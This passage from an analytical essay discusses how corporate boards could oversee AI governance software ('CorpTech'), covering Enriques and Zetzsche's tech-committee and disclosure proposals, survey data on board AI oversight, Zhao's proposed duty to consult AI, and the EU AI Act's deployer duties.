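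That would be hard to defend if the program really was better, and the gap between AI and professional forecasters had almost closed by the summer of 2026. It is also difficult to tell from outside whether directors exercised their own judgment or had decided beforehand to do what the system advised. If a board discusses a recommendation for an hour and then adopts it, the minutes will look much the same in either case.

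## Board expertise, technology committees and what the law should require

If managers may shape a company's software to serve their own interests, someone has to watch how they choose and use it. Enriques and Zetzsche propose a board committee and some compulsory disclosure. They do not expect the market to relieve boards of much of this work by rewarding suppliers whose software serves shareholders well.

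### Competition among suppliers

In 2020 the CorpTech industry was too young for anyone to know how many suppliers would survive. But software markets have tended to end up with a few dominant firms, because large suppliers have more data and lower costs, and customers find it expensive to switch. Enriques and Zetzsche thought the same would happen in CorpTech.

Even in such a market, one supplier might build a reputation for protecting shareholders, and the share prices of companies that bought its products might then rise. Enriques and Zetzsche think this could work for standard products, but most CorpTech has to fit the company that uses it, and managers have to tell the coders what the company needs. The more a supplier tailors a system to one customer, the more it depends on that customer's managers, and the less investors can judge the system by the supplier's reputation.

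Auditors have had the same trouble. Enron's executives pressed their auditor, Arthur Andersen, into ignoring risky accounting. An outsider can at least compare an audit with accepted standards, but Enriques and Zetzsche knew of no generally accepted standards for code.

Suppliers also have to sell what buyers want, and the buyers may be the managers the software is supposed to check. The authors add that nobody would need CorpTech if the buyers' interests fully matched those of shareholders. That goes too far, since an honest chief executive of a large bank would still want software that detects false accounts in the branches.

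Companies can now build many of these tools on a standard general-purpose language model. But managers still control the model's instructions and data, so an investor cannot work out what managers told it to do just from knowing which model the company bought.

### A committee to oversee the software

Executives have traditionally chosen their company's technology. Banks were an exception because they rely on algorithms to manage risk. Morgan Stanley, for example, set up a technology committee in 2015. By 2020 such committees were spreading to other industries, but they dealt mainly with cyberattacks and system failures. Enriques and Zetzsche knew of none that monitored conflicts of interest in the company's governance software. Many directors also had limited technical expertise. Enriques and Zetzsche cite a McKinsey survey in which about 45% of directors rated their competence in digitization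 as neutral or non-existent, and about 60% did so for cybersecurity.

The authors would give the task to the tech committee, or to another committee whose members know enough about technology. The committee would monitor negotiations with the coders, decide how the company manages its relationship with them afterwards, and review the design settings of the most important algorithms. It might also have a say in the pay of coders the company employs.

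If a program recommends the chief executive's pay, for example, the committee would ask who chose the companies for comparison and whether the supplier was hoping to sell the chief executive anything else. If an employee wrote the program, the committee would ask who sets that employee's bonus, because a coder whose bonus depends on the chief executive has a reason to make it recommend higher pay.

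Managers would still choose the software. Enriques and Zetzsche worry that a committee of independent directors would slow things down if it stood between managers and coders, because the systems depend on accurate details of how the business works. Governance software is also hard to separate from the rest of a company's technology.

This remedy is too weak for the problem they identify. Earlier in the article they expect CorpTech to strengthen monitoring if boards control "the CorpTech choice and application", but their proposal leaves the choice to management. Directors could instead choose the few tools that directly affect managers' interests, such as those for setting executive pay or checking transactions between managers and the company. These tools need little connection to production or sales, so the loss of efficiency should be small.

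Enriques and Zetzsche admit that a committee would be "no silver bullet". Independent directors know less than managers and have imperfect incentives. Algorithms are also hard to review. Reviewers can feed an algorithm data and examine the output, but they cannot reproduce all the conditions in which it will be used, and Enriques and Zetzsche knew of no way to review one that keeps learning. Some useful tests are simple, though, such as replacing the comparison companies in a program that recommends pay and seeing how far the recommendation falls.

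### Licences, sandboxes and published code

Enriques and Zetzsche would mostly leave the law unchanged. They expect companies to develop better practices as technology becomes more important, and think lawmakers should wait to see what those practices are. Companies also differ in how much they rely on employees' creativity, on intellectual property or on suppliers' custom-made parts. A rule that suited some could stop others from experimenting.

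They are particularly sceptical of licensing. Developers would concentrate on products they expected to get approved. A public authority would have too few experts, would work slowly, and might refuse new products for fear of being blamed if one failed. The state could leave approval to private firms, but someone would then have to supervise those firms, and supervising auditors and rating agencies has proved difficult.

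A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a new product under the supervision of a regulator, which learns about the product in the process. Enriques and Zetzsche think sandboxes offer shareholders little reassurance, because an algorithm may behave differently in a trial than in ordinary use, and one that keeps learning will soon differ from the version the regulator examined.

They take compulsory publication of code more seriously. Analysts and outside programmers could look for faults, investors could trade on what they found, and managers who expected this would have a reason to choose good software. But competitors could copy the code, so companies would invest less in writing it. To test the code properly, outsiders would also need the company's data, which the company has commercial and legal reasons to keep private. If they tested the code on other data and found a fault, managers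 could blame the data.

The code matters even less with a language model. A company's instructions to the model may fill only a page or two, and a director could read them without training in programming. A committee could therefore review them in private, which would avoid the problem of copying.

### What companies should disclose, and what they do disclose

The authors make one exception to their advice to wait. They want the law to make listed companies disclose how they govern their technology, either in the annual disclosures that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires or under the New York Stock Exchange's rules. Enriques and Zetzsche suggest that companies should explain:

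- whether they have a tech committee, or another committee that oversees CorpTech
- whether any director is a tech expert
- how they set coders' pay
- how the board oversees the design, development and upgrading of code
- whether the board regularly reviews existing systems.

Directors who have to describe their arrangements in public have a reason to improve them, and companies can learn from one another's disclosures. Shareholders can also put pressure on companies that lag behind. Enriques and Zetzsche suggested that software might help shareholders read the disclosures. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, a memorandum from the accounting firm EY, report that investors increasingly use AI to compare companies' filings and inform their votes. One investor told EY that companies can no longer hide things in the footnotes.

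Many large American companies already volunteer some of this information in their proxy statements, the documents they send shareholders before the annual meeting. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI in 2025. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee, according to *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026), on the same forum. The number of S&P 500 companies naming a committee for AI more than tripled in 2025, according to EY data reported in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Boards Increasingly Tout AI Expertise* (2025).

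Few of these are new, specialized committees. Henderson and Smith found that 17% of S&P 500 boards had technology committees in 2026, up from 10% in 2018. Most companies had expanded the role of an existing committee, usually the audit committee. This fits the proposal if the committee has the necessary knowledge, though an audit committee also has to oversee the accounts.

Smaller companies disclose much less. The voting adviser Institutional Shareholder Services found in January 2026 that only 245 of 3,048 American companies, or about 8%, disclosed board oversight of AI. Some of the others may oversee AI without mentioning it. In a 2024 survey by Glass Lewis, a rival adviser, 65% of American investors said companies should clearly disclose the board's role in governing AI (cited in Society for Corporate Governance, 2026).

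Henderson and Smith report that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. But only 5% of all directors had such experience. If boards have 11 members, those with any AI-experienced directors have about 1.5 on average (0.05 × 11 ÷ 0.37), so typically one or two. Companies also decide for themselves what counts as AI experience, so part of the increase may come from rewriting directors' biographies.

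So companies have adopted a good deal of what Enriques and Zetzsche recommended without a law requiring it, which supports their advice to wait. But the surveys count oversight of AI in general, mostly as a business opportunity or a risk. A company could be counted in all of these percentages even if no committee asks whether managers have an interest in the software that informs the board. Shareholders would learn more from Enriques and Zetzsche's list, which mentions coders' pay and code design.

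### Should the law require expert directors?

Enriques and Zetzsche want companies to disclose whether a director is a tech expert, but they do not want the law to require boards to have one. This broadly fits their earlier criticism of the EU's 2013 rules for bank boards.

Enriques and Zetzsche (2014), in *Quack Corporate Governance, Round III?*, argued that turning good practice into law "petrifies" it. One of their examples was compulsory training for new directors. A banking supervisor cannot know every bank well, so it will compare each bank's training with a standard programme. A bank with its own, perhaps better, programme has to spend time defending it, so it will probably adopt the standard one. Training then becomes a formality that benefits the consultants who sell it.

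They did not criticize the separate rule that bank directors must have sufficient knowledge, skills and experience. They accepted that expertise might help directors catch up with managers, but thought the gap in information was "bound to remain huge" anyway. They limited their argument to banks, but doubted that such rules would make more sense for other companies, since banks have special features that may justify more regulation.

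The 2014 article therefore supports their preference for disclosure without ruling out a requirement for expertise. Its reasoning suggests that if every S&P 500 board needed an AI expert, the 63% that cite none would have to recruit from a small pool or present a current director as an expert. The expert would still depend on managers for information about the company's systems.

The article also gives a reason to be careful about disclosure. Enriques and Zetzsche predicted that banks would all choose similar diversity targets once they had to publish them and supervisors compared the results. Companies that have to describe their tech committees might likewise copy the most respectable description. The pressure should be weaker if the main readers are shareholders, who cannot fine a company for being unusual. But large investors and voting advisers could still come to expect certain answers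 to the disclosure questions.

### A duty to consult AI

Jingchen Zhao, a professor at Nottingham Law School, proposes in *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions* that the law do much more by requiring boards to obtain suggestions from AI and disclose how they responded.

Zhao's argument starts from directors' existing duty to inform themselves before a decision. In Delaware, this duty covers all material information reasonably available to them. Zhao reasons that if AI can find relevant information in more data than people could read, that information is now reasonably available and directors should be expected to get it. In the proposed procedure, AI first discards unsuitable options, and the board then chooses among the rest. Directors could still decide how much weight to give the AI's advice.

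Zhao acknowledges that getting and maintaining the data could be expensive, and that directors might come to rely too much on AI and lose skills. The duty might therefore apply only to listed companies, or only to certain decisions, such as those about natural resources. A public body such as a securities commission could enforce it, since shareholders may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Even if few cases succeeded, the risk of being sued would encourage directors to comply.

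Enriques and Zetzsche do not discuss this proposal, but their argument about control is a partial answer to it. The board never considers the options the software has discarded, so whoever sets up the filter has more influence than whoever writes the final recommendation. Suppose a chief executive wants to keep a failing division. Staff could tell the program to exclude any option that costs more than a certain amount in the first year, and closing the division might disappear from the list. The directors would have consulted AI, as the law required, but they would know less than if they had asked what the alternatives were.

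Their objections to uniform rules also apply here. A board could satisfy the duty by asking a chatbot a question and filing the answer, much as a bank can satisfy a training rule with a standard course. To be safe, many boards would probably buy whichever product the enforcing authority seemed to accept. Enriques and Zetzsche warned in 2014 that a greater risk of liability makes bank directors follow the rest of their industry.

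These reasons do not refute Zhao's underlying point. As AI becomes cheaper and better, it gets harder for a board to justify making a major decision without it, and the ordinary duty to be informed can take account of that case by case. The second half of Zhao's proposal is closer to what Enriques and Zetzsche propose, since both involve disclosure. But Enriques and Zetzsche want companies to describe their standing arrangements, while Zhao would have them publish their response to each AI suggestion, which could reveal their strategy to competitors.

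### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already regulates AI across the economy, mainly to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans some practices and allows "high-risk" uses under detailed rules. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists employment, education and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Software that screens candidates for executive jobs could therefore count as high-risk, but advising a board on an acquisition is in none of the listed categories.

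The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of "deployers", the companies and public bodies that use high-risk AI systems. They must follow the supplier's instructions and put competent, trained people with sufficient authority in charge of oversight. If they control a system's input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and representative. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it seems dangerous. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

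None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The EU cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies. These problems lend some support to Enriques and Zetzsche's doubts about whether public authorities could run a licensing system, although the Act has a different purpose from protecting shareholders.

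Companies already have a duty concerning AI literacy, whether or not their systems are high-risk. The original Act required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Since July they have only had to take measures to support its development, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee any particular level. It explains that strict obligations did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. The two authors had made a similar point about compulsory training in banks.

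These duties fall on the company. Article 26 does not mention boards, and the literacy rule covers staff and others who operate or use AI for the company. That could include a director who works with an AI tool, but the rule does not require a company to appoint directors who understand AI.

In *Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Passador and Montagnani accept that the Act is not formally addressed to boards, but argue that it sets a standard for them in practice. They conclude that directors need technological literacy and that boards must set up AI governance committees. The Act's text offers limited support for these conclusions. Article 26 requires competence from the people who oversee a particular system, who need not be directors, and the July amendment weakened the general rule on literacy. Directors must see that their company obeys the Act, and a large employer's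 board may well want a committee for that, but this is far from a legal duty to have one.

The Act affects boards more directly in finance. It classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so many banks will be deployers (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Under Article 26, a financial firm fulfils its duty to monitor such a system by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. For banks, those rules include the 2013 directive that Enriques and Zetzsche criticized, which sets requirements for directors' knowledge and training.
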